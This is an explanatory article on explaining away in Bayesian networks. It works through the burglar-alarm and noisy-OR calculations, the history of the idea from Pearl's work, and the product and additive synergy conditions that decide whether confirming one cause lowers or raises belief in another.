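# Explaining away in Bayesian networks and its use in resolving competing explanations

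## Bayesian networks and the burglar alarm example

Explaining away is a pattern of reasoning with probabilities. When someone observes an effect that has two possible causes, both causes become more believable. If they then find evidence that one cause was present, belief in the other drops again, because the first already accounts for the effect. This happens even if the two causes are unrelated and could easily have occurred together. For example, a doctor who finds good evidence of one disease worries less about a second disease with the same symptoms. The name comes from artificial intelligence research of the 1980s, particularly the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work at the University of California, Los Angeles, on probability models called Bayesian networks.

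### Probability before and after evidence

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly to believe a claim. P(A) stands for the probability of claim A. The conditional probability P(A | B), read "A given B", is the probability of A on the supposition that B is true:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The probability of A given B is the share of the cases where B holds in which A also holds. A claim's prior is its probability before we take a piece of evidence into account, and its posterior is its probability afterwards.

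Evidence usually bears on a hypothesis in an awkward direction. People tend to know how often a cause produces an effect, and they want to know how probable the cause is now that they have seen the effect. Bayes' rule turns the one into the other. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The term P(E | H), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, is the likelihood.

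*Bayesian Networks without Tears* (Charniak, 1991), a tutorial for AI researchers who knew little probability theory, gives an everyday example. Charniak comes home one night, sees that an outdoor light is on, and wants to know whether his family is out. They are out on 15 percent of evenings. They leave the light on 60 percent of the time when they go out, but it is on only 5 percent of the time when they are at home, perhaps because they expect a guest.

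Out of 10,000 such evenings, the family is out on 1,500, and the light is on for 900 of those. They are at home on the other 8,500, and the light is on for 425 of those. The light is therefore on for 1,325 evenings in all, so the posterior probability that the family is out when the light is on is 900 / 1,325, or about 0.68, compared with a prior of 0.15.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The prior odds that the family is out are 15 to 85. The light is twelve times as likely to be on if they are out (0.60) as if they are in (0.05). Multiplying the prior odds by this factor, called the likelihood ratio, gives odds of 180 to 85, which is again a probability of 0.68.

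### What a Bayesian network is

One hypothesis and one clue are easy to handle, but many of each are harder. A joint distribution fully describes how several variables are related by assigning a probability to every combination of their values. Five yes-or-no variables have 32 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. Nobody could fill in a table that large, and Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, doubted that people carry anything like it in their heads. He observed that people quickly judge how likely a patient with a certain disease is to develop a certain complication, but hesitate over the probability that a long list of things is true at once. He concluded that human knowledge comes in small clusters of related claims.

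A Bayesian network stores it that way, as a directed graph without cycles. Each node is a variable and has a table of its probabilities given its parents. "Directed" means that the links are arrows, and a node's parents are the nodes whose arrows point to it. "Without cycles" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

Charniak's household makes a network of five nodes. Whether the family is out affects whether the light is on. It also affects whether the dog is out in the yard, because the family puts her there when they leave. They also put her there when she has bowel trouble. And whether the dog is out affects whether Charniak hears barking. "Dog out" therefore has two parents, and its conditional probability table needs a row for each combination of their values:

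| Family out | Bowel trouble | Probability that the dog is out |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.99 |
| yes | no | 0.90 |
| no | yes | 0.97 |
| no | no | 0.30 |

The light needs two numbers (0.60 and 0.05), and so does the barking. Charniak hears it with probability 0.7 if the dog is out and 0.01 if she is in, since he sometimes mistakes another dog for his own. A node without parents needs only a prior, which is 0.15 for the family being out and 0.01 for bowel trouble. The network needs ten numbers in all, while the full joint table would need 31, because its 32 entries sum to 1. The difference grows quickly with size, and for a network twice as large, Charniak counts 21 numbers against 1,023.

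The ten numbers are enough because the joint distribution is the product of the tables:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The probability that the family is out, the dog is healthy, the light is on, the dog is in the yard and Charniak hears her is 0.15 × 0.99 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 0.056. Any other question reduces to adding up products like this one. To find the probability that the family is out when the light is on but Charniak hears no barking, we add the products for every combination that fits those two facts, then take the share of that total in which the family is out. The result is 0.5, down from 0.68 when only the light is known.

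The short product depends on assumptions about which variables are independent. Two variables are marginally independent if, when nothing else has been observed, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other, so that P(A | B) = P(A). In Charniak's network, the family's whereabouts and the dog's digestion are marginally independent. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third, C, if learning one doesn't change the probability of the other once C is known, so that P(A | B, C) = P(A | C). The family's whereabouts and the barking are conditionally independent in this way. An empty house makes barking more probable, but once we know whether the dog is in the yard, learning that the house is empty doesn't change the probability of barking.

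Marginal independence does not imply conditional independence, because two independent variables can become dependent once we observe an effect they share. In Charniak's example, whether his family is at home and whether the dog has bowel trouble are independent, but both affect whether the dog is in the yard. If Charniak sees the dog in the yard, the probability of bowel trouble is about 2.5 percent. If he then learns that his family is at home, it rises to about 3.2 percent.

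The arrows in these examples run from cause to effect. Bayesian networks can be drawn otherwise, but this direction usually makes the graph far simpler. Pearl's illustration is a row of independent coins and a detector that goes off if any of them lands heads. If the coins are added to the graph first, it needs only one arrow from each coin to the detector. Starting with the detector also requires an arrow between every pair of coins, because the coins are no longer independent once the detector's state is given.

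### Mr. Holmes drives home

The story that gave explaining away its name appeared in Kim and Pearl's short 1983 conference paper, *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*. A neighbour phones Mr. Holmes to say she hears a burglar alarm from the direction of his house. As he gets ready to rush home, he remembers that an earthquake set the alarm off last time. On the drive, he hears a radio report of an earthquake 200 miles away.

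The earthquake report makes a burglary less likely because, as Kim and Pearl put it, it "explains away" the alarm. If Holmes had heard nothing about the alarm, news of an earthquake would not change his belief in a burglary, because the two events are independent. The neighbour's call about the alarm raised the probability of both. Once an earthquake can account for the alarm, the alarm is weaker evidence of a burglary, and the probability of burglary falls part of the way back towards its prior. How far it falls depends on the alarm's conditional probability table.

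The network has arrows from "burglary" and "earthquake" to "alarm", from "alarm" to "phone call", and from "earthquake" to "radio report". There is no arrow between burglary and earthquake. The four rows of the alarm's probability table, which cover neither event, earthquake alone, burglary alone, and both, fully define their interaction.

Kim and Pearl describe the burglary and the earthquake as "a priori independent and so, not mutually exclusive". Independent events must be able to happen together, as long as each has some chance of happening. If a burglary and an earthquake could not both happen, learning of one would reduce the probability of the other to zero, with or without an alarm, so the two would be strongly dependent.

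The order of events also matters. If Holmes had heard the newscast before anyone telephoned, it should not have changed his belief in a burglary. Kim and Pearl check that their updating method, in which neighbouring nodes exchange messages, behaves this way, and call it "a pleasing characteristic". Without it, merely imagined effects could increase belief in a hypothesis.

Researchers have long used variations of the story. In *The Certainty Factor Model*, the caller is Dr. Watson, a tasteless practical joker, so Holmes must also consider whether the alarm sounded at all.

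### Why one cause per variable was not enough

Kim and Pearl needed the burglar alarm story because Pearl's earlier networks could not represent it properly. In 1982, Pearl's *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* showed how to update beliefs efficiently in tree-shaped networks, where every node except the topmost has exactly one parent. A node may have many possible values, such as a list of organisms that might be causing an infection, but those values are mutually exclusive.

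Fitting Holmes's alarm into a tree requires combining its rival causes into a single variable. The obvious way is a node for "what happened today" with the states burglary, earthquake and neither. In that model the radio report reduces the probability of a burglary, but for the wrong reason. The probabilities of the three states must sum to 1, so a confirmed earthquake rules out a burglary completely, even when the alarm is silent.

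Pearl had already mentioned a remedy in 1982: give the variable one state for every combination of causes (neither, burglary alone, earthquake alone, or both). This gets the probabilities right, but each further cause doubles the number of states, so ten causes need 1,024. Kim and Pearl objected mainly that this is unnatural. They wrote that people weigh causes against one another as separate variables, each belonging to its own area of knowledge. What Holmes knows about crime in his street should not be combined in one variable with what he knows about earthquakes.

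In their 1983 networks, a node could therefore have several parents. There could still be at most one path between any two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows, so the efficient updating used for trees also worked for these networks.

### From a phrase in quotation marks to a technical term

In 1983 "explains away" was used once, as an ordinary verb in quotation marks. The networks still went by various names, and *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl, 1985) was an early paper to use the one that lasted. In a workshop paper of about the same time, *A Constraint-Propagation Approach to Probabilistic Reasoning*, Pearl described the interaction in general terms, saying that it is "colloquially termed 'explaining away'" and occurs even between marginally independent causes. The example of the doctor and the two diseases comes from that paper.

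Pearl's long 1986 article retold the Holmes story and added an example from language. A speaker says that John could not walk straight and must have got drunk again, but that the blood on his shirt showed it was a different matter. A reader who follows this now attributes John's unsteady walk to an injury instead of drink. Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, which became the standard reference, included a section titled "Multiple Causes and 'Explaining Away'".

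*Embracing Causality in Formal Reasoning* (Pearl, 1987) points out that two causes of a common effect compete with each other, while two effects of a common cause support each other. The causes interact when the effect has been confirmed, whereas the effects interact only while their cause is still in doubt. Pearl was addressing reasoning by default rules, which hold unless something blocks them. "If the car does not start, the battery is probably dead" is a decent rule, but nobody should apply it if they know that the starter has burned out, the tank is empty or the spark plugs are missing. Pearl thought it hopeless to write every such exception into the rule, and obvious that people don't. Recognising a burned-out starter as a rival cause is enough for them to set the rule aside.

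The expert systems of the day had this difficulty. MYCIN, a medical program and the best-known example, stored its knowledge as rules from evidence to hypothesis, each with a "certainty factor" between −1 and 1 for how much the evidence should change belief. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), tried to write Holmes's situation in this form. The rule "if alarm, then burglary" needs a high number when there has been no earthquake report and a low one when there has, but a rule can hold only one number. One solution is to write a separate rule for each combination of observations. In their version, a phone call without an announcement supports burglary at 0.8, and a phone call with one at 0.1. But if the broadcast is garbled and Holmes has to infer the earthquake from many small clues, the number of rules grows exponentially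 with the number of clues, and the simple causal story underneath becomes hard to see.

In *Bayesian Networks*, a handbook article written around 2000, Pearl and Russell singled out explaining away as the form of reasoning that was especially hard to model "in any natural way" in rule-based systems and neural networks. They argued that the arrows of a Bayesian network represent causal connections in the world, so inference can run along them in either direction, whereas the links in the other two kinds of system represent the flow of information during reasoning. Heckerman and Horvitz had already shown the problem in detail for rule-based systems. The article offers no comparable demonstration for neural networks, and it concerns the networks of its time, which long predate today's language models.

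Neural network researchers also took up the idea. The University of Toronto's *Explaining away*, an undated tutorial slide that credits Pearl, shows a three-unit network in which either an earthquake or a truck can make a house jump. Its weights make each cause very rare and give the house an even chance of jumping if exactly one of them occurs. If the house jumps, the probability of the truck is about one half. Learning that an earthquake occurred lowers that probability to roughly 1 in 11,000. The network's links run from cause to effect, though, so it is a Bayesian network whose probability tables are computed from weights.

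## What explaining away is, with a worked calculation

Let A and B be two possible causes of an effect E. Explaining away occurs when

P(A | E, B) < P(A | E)

In Holmes's case, A is the burglary, B the earthquake and E the alarm. Among occasions when the alarm sounds, burglaries are rarer on those with an earthquake than they are overall. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), a survey of research on causal beliefs, gives the same definition. Both sides of the inequality are conditional on the alarm, so it compares Holmes's belief in a burglary after he learns of the alarm with his belief after he also learns of the earthquake. His belief before he heard anything is not part of the comparison.

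Augmentation is the counterpart for when Holmes rules the earthquake out:

P(A | E, not B) > P(A | E)

*Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with Ling fever, an invented tropical disease carried by three types of mosquito. If someone has the fever and tests rule out a bite from an infected mosquito of one type, bites from infected mosquitoes of the other two types become more likely, because something must still explain the fever.

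Explaining away and augmentation always occur together, because belief in A given the effect is a weighted average:

P(A | E) = P(B | E) × P(A | E, B) + P(not B | E) × P(A | E, not B)

Given the effect, belief in A is an average of what it would be with B present and with B absent, weighted by the probability of each. So if confirming B lowers belief in A, ruling B out must raise it, provided that the effect alone doesn't settle whether B was present. Some researchers therefore compare belief in A with B present and with B absent directly. Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, counts a case as explaining away if A is less probable with B present than with B absent, given the effect both times. This test picks out the same cases as the definition above but measures a wider gap, so the sizes of explaining away reported in different studies are not always comparable.

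### The noisy-OR rule

How far belief moves depends on the effect's conditional probability table, which doubles in length with every further cause. Modellers often avoid filling in the whole table by assuming a noisy-OR, in which each present cause independently has some chance of producing the effect:

P(E | the causes present) = 1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × …

The product has one factor for each cause that is present. The strength of cause i, vᵢ, is the chance that it produces the effect when it is present, so 1 − vᵢ is the chance that it fails to. The leak, λ, is the chance that the effect occurs when no listed cause is present. For an alarm, the leak covers cats, faulty wiring and anything else the model leaves out. The effect fails to occur only if the leak and every cause present fail to produce it. These failures are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and subtracting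 the result from 1 gives the probability of the effect.

If every strength is 1 and the leak is 0, the rule becomes a logical OR, so the effect occurs exactly when at least one cause is present. The leak acts like an extra cause that is always present, and *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (Provan, 2013) treats it that way in a diagnostic network built entirely from leaky noisy-ORs.

The independence assumption is a real restriction, because it requires that an earthquake make the burglar neither better nor worse at setting off the alarm. In *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, Henrion (2013) checked the noisy-OR rule against an expert's judgement while building a network to diagnose root disorders in apple trees. A plant pathologist had estimated the probability that a tree grows late in the season for all eight combinations of late pruning, late fertilising and a warm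 autumn. He put it at 0.1 with none of them, 0.6 with a warm autumn alone, 0.8 with late pruning alone, and 0.9 with those two together. The noisy-OR calculates 0.91 for the pair from the base rate and the single-cause figures. Henrion judged the two full tables "almost identical for most purposes", and the noisy-OR needs four estimates instead of eight. This comparison covers only one expert and one effect, but it suggests that the rule can reasonably summarise what a specialist believes.

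Sources differ in what "strength" includes. In the formula above, the strengths exclude the leak. Henrion's expert instead gave the probability of the effect when one listed cause is present and unlisted causes can still act. These estimates include the leak, so Henrion's version of the formula divides it out.

### The alarm calculation

Suppose that a burglary and an earthquake each have a prior of 0.1, which is far too high for most streets but keeps the arithmetic readable. They are independent, each has a strength of 0.8, and the leak is 0.05. The noisy-OR then gives the alarm's conditional probability table:

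- With neither cause, the probability of an alarm is the leak, 0.05.
- With one cause, it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.81.
- With both, it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.962.

There are four joint cases. Because the causes are independent, the prior of each case is the product of the probabilities of its two parts. Multiplying that prior by the probability of an alarm in that case gives the probability that the case occurs and the alarm sounds. Dividing this by the sum over all four cases gives the posterior probability of the case given the alarm.

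| Burglary | Earthquake | Prior | Probability of alarm | Case and alarm | Posterior after alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.04050 | 0.207 |
| yes | no | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.07290 | 0.372 |
| no | yes | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.07290 | 0.372 |
| yes | yes | 0.01 | 0.962 | 0.00962 | 0.049 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0.19592 | 1 |

Suppose for now that Holmes knows for certain that the alarm sounded. His belief in a burglary is then the share of the total that comes from the two rows with a burglary:

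P(burglary | alarm) = (0.07290 + 0.00962) / 0.19592 ≈ 0.42

If he then confirms an earthquake, the two rows without one drop out. The remaining rows add up to 0.08252, and only the last of them contains a burglary:

P(burglary | alarm, earthquake) = 0.00962 / 0.08252 ≈ 0.12

If he rules the earthquake out instead, the other two rows remain:

P(burglary | alarm, no earthquake) = 0.07290 / (0.04050 + 0.07290) ≈ 0.64

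Holmes's belief in a burglary therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.42 when he learns that the alarm sounded, and then either falls to 0.12 or rises to 0.64. The alarm also raises the probability that both events happened from 0.01 to 0.049, about fivefold, so the two are compatible even though they compete.

Odds make it easier to see where the drop comes from. Without an earthquake, an alarm is 16.2 times as likely if there is a burglar as if there isn't (0.81 against 0.05). This turns prior odds of 1 to 9 into 16.2 to 9, a probability of 0.64. During an earthquake, the alarm will probably sound anyway, and a burglar only raises its probability from 0.81 to 0.962. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.19, so the alarm is weak evidence of a burglary and barely changes the odds. Before Holmes knows whether there was an earthquake, he has to average over both possibilities, which gives a ratio of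 about 6.5.

Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, prove that in a leaky noisy-OR model, once the effect is observed, learning that one cause is present never makes another more likely, whatever the causal strengths and the leak. It can make another cause more likely in models that combine causes differently, and a property called product synergy determines whether the probability rises or falls.

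### How far belief can fall

At 0.12, belief in a burglary ends up slightly above its prior of 0.10. A short proof shows that this is no accident of the numbers. Bayes' rule in odds form, with B taken as given throughout, is

P(A | E, B) / P(not A | E, B) = [P(A | B) / P(not A | B)] × [P(E | A, B) / P(E | not A, B)]

If the causes are independent, P(A | B) equals P(A), so the first bracket is the prior odds of A. The second bracket is at least 1 if A doesn't make E less likely when B is present. Multiplying odds by at least 1 can't reduce them, so P(A | E, B) is then at least P(A). It is strictly greater if A makes E more likely when B is present and A was initially uncertain.

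In a noisy-OR, the amount by which A still raises the probability of E is easy to write down:

P(E | A, B) − P(E | not A, B) = (1 − λ) × (1 − v_B) × v_A

This is the probability that neither the leak nor the earthquake triggers the alarm but the burglar does. In the example it is 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.152, the difference between 0.962 and 0.81. Holmes's belief in a burglary stays above its prior because the earthquake might not have triggered the alarm, in which case something else did.

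If the earthquake is certain to trigger the alarm, that possibility disappears. The earthquake's strength is 1, the difference is zero, and the alarm is equally probable with or without a burglar. Belief in a burglary then returns to exactly 0.10, its value before Holmes learned of the alarm.

Bishop (2006), in *Graphical Models*, gives an example where belief again falls almost to its prior. A car's fuel gauge reads empty 20 percent of the time when the tank is full and the battery is charged, 80 percent of the time when only one of the two has failed, and 90 percent when the tank is empty and the battery is flat. Each fault has a prior of 0.1. When the gauge reads empty, the probability of an empty tank rises to 0.257, and finding that the battery is flat lowers it to 0.111. It stays 0.011 above the prior because an empty tank still makes the reading a little more likely when the battery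 is flat (0.9 against 0.8). If the battery turned out to be charged, the probability of an empty tank would instead rise to about 0.31. A noisy-OR would give 0.95 rather than 0.9 for the two faults together, so explaining away doesn't depend on that rule.

The size of the effect depends a lot on the inputs. The following table shows the probability of a burglary at each stage of the alarm example when we change one input at a time.

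| Change to the example | After the alarm | Earthquake confirmed | Earthquake ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Earthquakes always trigger the alarm | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| No leak | 0.53 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Leak of 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Both priors 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Both priors 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Without a leak, ruling out the earthquake makes a burglary certain, since nothing else could have set off the alarm. This is a good reason to include a leak in any model that might be missing a cause. With a leak of 0.5, the alarm sounds so often for no listed reason that it is only weak evidence of a burglary, and learning of an earthquake can lower the probability of a burglary only slightly. A high prior has a similar effect. Someone who was already 90 percent sure of a burglary learns almost nothing from the alarm, and explaining away shrinks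 to less than one percentage point.

Belief can fall below the prior only if one of the proof's conditions fails. Suppose that burglars who strike during an earthquake often cut the alarm cable, so that the alarm sounds only half the time when both occur. An alarm during an earthquake is then evidence against a burglary, and the probability of a burglary drops to about 0.06. Belief can also fall below the prior if the causes are negatively related from the start, for example if burglars stay at home during earthquakes.

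Some psychologists have separate words for these outcomes. Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, use "explaining away" for a fall back to the starting level and "discounting" for a fall below it, though they note that people often use the two interchangeably. Holmes's 0.12 fits neither definition. Work on Bayesian networks usually uses the broader definition of explaining away, which covers any fall from P(A | E). Khemlani and Oppenheimer also write that it isn't clear whether discounting below the starting level is optimal. For independent causes, the proof shows that such a fall is correct exactly when A makes the effect less likely in the presence of B.

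### Common misreadings

The drop from 0.42 to 0.12 reflects what Holmes learns from the radio about which kind of day he is probably having, given that the alarm has sounded. Earthquakes don't deter burglars in the example, since burglars break in on 10 percent of days with an earthquake and on 10 percent of days without one. Agosta (2013), in *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" node distributions*, gives a similar example with cats. A visitor who sees paw prints in a house and then meets a blue Persian has less reason to suspect that a red tabby lives there too, even though the Persian does nothing to keep tabbies out. Agosta adds that the example strictly requires owners of Persians to be as likely as other people to own a tabby. Druzdzel and Henrion observe that the variables need not be causally related at all, since the conditions for this kind of inference are purely probabilistic.

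The earthquake only removes support for a burglary that the alarm had supplied. On its own, it is not evidence against a burglary, and the alarm and the earthquake together still leave a burglary slightly more probable than it was at the start. By contrast, security camera footage showing an empty hallway all afternoon would lower the probability of a burglary whether or not an alarm had sounded, and could take it well below 0.10. Someone who treats the earthquake like the footage will be too confident that the house is safe.

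The rival cause doesn't have to be certain either. Druzdzel and Henrion define explaining away in terms of an increase in the probability of one cause. In their example, either good weather or an efficient fertiliser could explain a farmer's excellent crop, and anything that makes good weather more probable makes an efficient fertiliser less probable. For Holmes, suppose that the radio report is garbled, and that he is five times as likely to hear such a report if there has been an earthquake as if there hasn't. After the alarm, hearing the report raises the probability of an earthquake from 0.42 to 0.78 and lowers that of a burglary from 0.42 to 0.23. The probability of a burglary falls linearly as that of an earthquake rises, from 0.64 when there was certainly no earthquake to 0.12 when there certainly was one.

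The effect can be uncertain too. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, speak of causes of an "observed or believed event", and Cruz and colleagues consider a patient whose rash suggests Ling fever but who has no firm diagnosis. Under a noisy-OR, explaining away and augmentation still occur, but the changes are smaller. The calculation above treated the alarm as certain, but Holmes has only his neighbour's report of it. If she is ten times as likely to phone when the alarm has sounded as when it hasn't, her call raises the probability of a burglary to 0.30 instead of 0.42. Confirming the earthquake then lowers it to 0.11, and ruling the earthquake out raises it to 0.39.

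## When confirming one cause lowers, raises or leaves belief in another

Confirming an earthquake lowered the probability of a burglary in the alarm example, but that result depended on the alarm's conditional probability table. With a different table, confirming one cause can raise belief in the other or leave it unchanged. If the causes are independent, whether belief rises, falls or stays the same depends only on how probable the effect is with both causes, with each alone and with neither.

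### The condition for two independent causes

Suppose that A and B are independent, that each is either present or absent, and that the effect E has occurred. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds of A when B is present are the prior odds of A times P(E | A, B) / P(E | not A, B). When B is absent, they are the same prior odds times P(E | A, not B) / P(E | not A, not B). Dividing the first by the second cancels the priors and leaves a ratio of likelihoods:

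R = [P(E | A, B) × P(E | not A, not B)] / [P(E | A, not B) × P(E | not A, B)]

If R is below 1, A is less probable when B is present than when B is absent, which is explaining away. If R is above 1, confirming B raises belief in A, and if R is exactly 1, confirming B makes no difference. For Holmes's alarm, R is (0.962 × 0.05) / (0.81 × 0.81), or about 0.073. Once the alarm has sounded, the odds of a burglary with an earthquake are therefore about a fourteenth of the odds without an earthquake.

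The priors still affect how far the probability moves, as the alarm example showed. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, derive the same ratio for epidemiology, where two traits that both affect who ends up in a study can appear falsely associated. They also measure the association by covariance and by differences in probability. The priors appear in those formulas only as a positive multiplier, so they never change the sign.

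To shorten what follows, let q_AB, q_A, q_B and q_0 stand for the probability of the effect with both causes, with A alone, with B alone and with neither. R equals 1 when

q_AB / q_0 = (q_A / q_0) × (q_B / q_0)

Confirming B leaves belief in A unchanged if the two causes together multiply the probability of the effect by the product of their separate multipliers. A burglary makes the alarm 16.2 times as probable, and so does an earthquake. For confirming one to leave belief in the other unchanged, both together would have to make the alarm about 262 times as probable, which would raise its probability from 0.05 to about 13. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, explaining away was unavoidable here, whatever probability the table gave for the alarm when both events occur. The same holds whenever q_A × q_B is greater than q_0. This may be part of why explaining away is so common, since the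 inequality holds when each cause is fairly reliable and the effect seldom occurs without them.

The numerator of R minus its denominator, q_AB × q_0 − q_A × q_B, has the same sign as the change in belief in one cause when the other is confirmed. Researchers call this comparison product synergy. Negative product synergy means that confirming one cause lowers belief in the other, which is explaining away. Positive product synergy means that confirming one raises belief in the other, and zero means it has no effect. *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (2013) describes negative product synergy as the most common kind.

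Henrion and Druzdzel (2013) noted in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, which first appeared in 1991, that people had discussed explaining away informally but nobody seemed to have stated exactly when it applies. They proved that the comparison above is necessary and sufficient for independent two-valued causes. Wellman and Henrion (1991) treated the same question in *Qualitative Intercausal Relations, or Explaining Explaining Away*. In their 1993 article, they added that the relation between causes justifies Occam's razor, the preference for explanations that assume less. If a confirmed disease makes other explanations of a symptom less necessary, a diagnostic program can drop many combinations of diseases early in its search.

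### Causes that work alone and causes that need each other

The noisy-OR rule gives a particularly simple result. Putting its four probabilities into the comparison and multiplying out, nearly everything cancels:

q_AB × q_0 − q_A × q_B = −(1 − λ) × v_A × v_B

Here λ is the leak and v_A and v_B are the strengths of the causes. The right-hand side can't be positive, and it is zero only if one of the causes never produces the effect or if the effect always occurs anyway. Otherwise, a noisy-OR produces explaining away once we know the effect is present. For the alarm, the product synergy is −0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.608.

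If the effect is known to be absent, the same comparison uses the probabilities that E does not occur. In a noisy-OR, this probability is (1 − λ)(1 − v_A)(1 − v_B) with both causes present and 1 − λ with neither. The product of these two equals the product of the probabilities for each cause alone, so product synergy is zero. If Holmes knows that his alarm has stayed silent, the silence lowers the probabilities of a burglary and an earthquake separately. The probability of a burglary is then about 0.022, whether or not he hears of an earthquake.

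The reverse of explaining away occurs when an effect requires both causes. Henrion and Druzdzel's example is a fire that requires both flammable material and an ignition source. The fire produces smoke, which can also come from elsewhere. Suppose fuel and a spark are independent, each with a prior of 0.1, and smoke has a probability of 0.81 if both are present and 0.05 otherwise. Seeing smoke raises the probability of a spark from 0.10 to 0.22. Finding fuel raises it further, to 0.64, because a spark could now account for the smoke. If there is no fuel, a spark could not have caused the smoke, so its probability returns to 0.10.

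This reversal requires that the smoke could have some other source. In a noisy-AND without a leak, the effect occurs only if every cause is present. Seeing the smoke therefore proves there was a spark, and finding fuel adds nothing to that. *A generic qualitative characterization of independence of causal influence* (van Gerven, Lucas and van der Weide, 2008) accordingly lists the product synergy of the AND rule as zero when the effect is present. It lists the synergy as negative when the effect is absent, because a room full of dry paper that has not caught fire has probably not had a spark in it. In the smoke example, the probability of a spark given no smoke is 0.09, and finding fuel lowers it to 0.02.

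So one pair of causes can have a different product synergy for each value of the effect. Van Gerven and colleagues' main example is a patient with dangerously high blood pressure from a kidney infection, who may receive a blood pressure drug, an antibiotic, both or neither. The blood pressure drug works in 30 percent of patients who take it and the antibiotic in 60 percent, but the drugs interact, so a patient in whom both work dies. With the example's figures, an ill patient's chance of survival is 0.10 untreated, 0.37 with the blood pressure drug, 0.64 with the antibiotic and 0.57 with both.

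Suppose doctors prescribe each drug to half of such patients, independently of the other. Among the survivors, the probability that a patient took the blood pressure drug is 0.56, and learning that they took the antibiotic lowers it to 0.47, because either drug alone could have saved them. Among those who died, the probability is 0.46, and learning that they took the antibiotic raises it to 0.55, because the combination of drugs is a good explanation of a death.

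### Additive synergy

Before product synergy there was additive synergy, which Wellman had defined in the late 1980s for networks that record only the directions of influences. It compares sums instead of products:

q_AB + q_0 compared with q_A + q_B

Additive synergy is positive if two causes together raise the probability of the effect by more than the sum of what each adds alone. This is closer to what people usually mean when they say that two causes reinforce each other. It is useful for predicting the effect, but it does not determine how confirming one cause changes belief in the other.

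Renooij, in a graduation thesis on such networks, illustrates additive synergy with baseball. A fielder makes an error with probability 0.05 in ordinary conditions, 0.20 if the ball has spin, 0.30 if it is raining and 0.70 with both. Spin alone adds 0.15 and rain alone adds 0.25, but together they add 0.65, so additive synergy is positive. After an error, learning that it was raining still makes spin less likely, because product synergy is negative (0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 is less than 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06). If spin and rain each have a prior of 0.5, the error raises the probability of spin to 0.72, and rain then lowers it to 0.70. Product synergy would be negative even if an error were certain with both, since 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 is also less than 0.06.

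The following table compares the four examples so far. A positive number in the last two columns means that confirming one cause raises belief in the other.

| Effect and its causes | Neither | First alone | Second alone | Both | Additive synergy | Product synergy, effect present | Product synergy, effect absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm: burglary, earthquake | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.962 | −0.608 | −0.608 | 0 |
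| Fielding error: spin, rain | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.250 | −0.025 | −0.275 |
| Smoke: fuel, spark | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | +0.760 | +0.038 | −0.722 |
| Survival: two drugs | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.568 | −0.342 | −0.180 | +0.162 |

In every row, the last column equals the one before it minus the additive synergy. Van Gerven and colleagues prove that this always holds for two-valued variables by replacing each probability with 1 minus itself and multiplying out. This also shows why the causes in a noisy-OR stay independent when the effect is absent. A noisy-OR's additive synergy equals its product synergy for a present effect, so subtracting one from the other gives zero.

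The two synergies are also connected through their break-even points. Additive synergy is zero when q_AB equals q_A + q_B − q_0, and product synergy is zero when q_AB equals q_A × q_B / q_0. The second value exceeds the first by

(q_A − q_0) × (q_B − q_0) / q_0

This is positive if each cause raises the probability of the effect when it acts alone. For such causes, positive additive synergy is necessary but not sufficient to reverse explaining away. The fielding error has positive additive synergy but does not reverse explaining away, because 0.70 is above the additive break-even point of 0.45 but far below the multiplicative one of 1.2, which no probability can reach. Renooij proves the corresponding rule for causes that push the effect in the same direction: positive product synergy implies positive additive synergy, and negative additive synergy implies negative product synergy.

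Negative additive synergy does not guarantee negative product synergy when only one of the two causes raises the effect, although Henrion and Druzdzel write that one is enough. Suppose the effect has probability 0.5 with neither cause, 0.8 with A alone, 0.1 with B alone and 0.2 with both, so that A raises it and B lowers it. Additive synergy is then negative, because 0.2 + 0.5 is less than 0.8 + 0.1, but product synergy is positive, because 0.2 × 0.5 is greater than 0.8 × 0.1.

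Statisticians face the same issue when they ask whether two causes interact, because the answer depends on the scale. In *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*, Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023) model the logarithm of the effect's probability as the sum of a term for each cause and an interaction term. For two-valued causes, this interaction term is the logarithm of R. They show that it also determines the distortion when one of the causes is a count or, under a standard linear model, a continuous measurement.

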